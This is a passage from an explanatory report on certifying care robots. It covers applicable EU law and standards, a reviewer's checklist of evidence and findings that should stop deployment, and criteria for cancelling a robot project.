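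> In the design model, the robot calls for help within four minutes of detecting a fall if the person agrees. In tests with similar residents, it detected 23 of 34 falls. It has not replaced any staff checks.

A manager who reads this would be much less likely to send the night staff home. The certificate should also list the software version and every rule the team left out of the check.

### What law and standards require

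A company's legal duties don't depend on which method of checking it uses. In the European Union, three product laws matter most for a care robot, and data-protection law also applies to its cameras and health records.

The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Manufacturers must assess risks and meet the regulation's safety requirements before they sell a machine. The requirements cover some normative matters, including psychological stress caused by interacting with the machine. Where relevant, autonomous machines must also respond to people appropriately and communicate what they are going to do and why. An independent body must assess any machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function. The regulation excludes some household appliances that other EU product laws cover, so the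 maker of a home robot must first establish which law applies.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight for high-risk systems. Developers must test these systems before release against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU laws, such as medical devices. The amendments change more than the dates, so a robot maker needs to work from the amended text.

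Annex III covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. A dressing robot that estimates distress this way to apply the curtain rule might therefore count as high-risk.

**The Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745** applies if the manufacturer intends the robot for a medical purpose, such as monitoring a disease or compensating for a disability. Reminding someone to add pasta to boiling water probably isn't a medical purpose, but tracking the symptoms of Parkinson's disease would be. If the regulation applies, the manufacturer needs clinical evidence that the robot is safe and performs as intended.

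Three standards offer more specific help:

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Safety of personal care robots, including hazards from wrong autonomous decisions |
| BS 8611 | Guidance on identifying ethical hazards, such as deception and loss of privacy, and reducing the risks |
| IEEE 7000 | A process for finding out what stakeholders value and turning it into requirements for a system |

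Of the three, IEEE 7000 is closest to the SLEEC process, because it also leads from values to requirements that engineers can trace through the design. But none of these laws or standards requires formal verification of normative rules, so a company could meet all of them without checking its rules for timed conflicts.

Formal checks can still provide useful evidence. A developer could set a threshold in advance for the AI Act's tests, such as "calls for help within four minutes of detecting a fall". But a robot that passes every SLEEC check may still be illegal to sell, since its arm might press too hard.

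### What a reviewer should ask for

Before deployment, someone outside the development team should review the evidence and have the authority to stop the release. The table lists the documents this reviewer needs:

| Document | Question it answers | Finding that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| List of capabilities and intended users | What can the robot sense and do, and for whom? | An emergency rule needs an ability the robot lacks |
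| Record of who wrote the rules and how they settled disagreements | Whose norms are these? | No users or carers took part, or they still disagree about an emergency or an intimate task |
| The rules, with an approved table of cases | Do the rules mean what people intended? | In a serious case, the rules require nothing, or two tools read them differently |
| Report on the rule set, with the list of named harms | Can the robot obey the rules, and do they prevent these harms? | A conflict can block a call for help, or the rules permit a serious harm |
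| Report on the design check, including omitted rules | Does the control software follow the rules? | An unexplained counterexample, or a required response missing from the model |
| Detection and recognition rates | Does the robot notice and understand people like its users? | Nobody has measured the rates, or no backup covers the failures |
| Tests of the complete robot, including its enforcer | Does the right action happen in time? | Calls don't connect, or the enforcer blocks help that someone asked for |
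| Legal file | May the company sell this robot for this use? | A required assessment is missing |
| Plan for trials, monitoring and updates | Who will notice a failure and respond? | Nobody is on duty to answer alerts, or the user can't withdraw |

The reviewer should first confirm that every report describes the version the company plans to release. They shouldn't combine the results into a single score, because nine good reports about reminders can't make up for one conflict that blocks an emergency call. Less serious problems, such as a redundant rule or a reminder that sometimes comes a minute late, can wait until after release if someone records them and sets a date for fixing them.

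Some findings that stop deployment can be resolved with a simple repair and another check, while others require the company to remove a function. If the ALMI robot couldn't reliably tell whether a person was responsive, the company could remove the emergency function and sell a robot that only helped with cooking. It would have to tell families very clearly that the robot wouldn't call for help, because they might otherwise assume it would.

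### When to cancel

Calinescu and colleagues describe three reasons for cancelling a project. The people involved may be unable to agree on the requirements. The robot may need an ability that is technically impossible or too expensive. Or the team may remove so many troublesome capabilities that the robot is no longer useful. For example, a dressing robot without cameras would protect privacy better, but it might not be able to find the user's arm.

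Cancelling deployment may also deprive people of help they need, so the reviewer should compare the robot with the care people would actually receive without it. If the robot adds to that care and its failures leave people no worse off, a limited release may be better than none.

The balance changes if people would give up other help, for example by no longer wearing their alarm pendants because they trusted the robot. If the robot then missed a fall, someone who would otherwise have got help could be left on the floor for hours. If the company can't prevent this by improving the robot or restricting its use, it should cancel the project and publish the reason, so that other companies can learn of the problem before it causes an accident.
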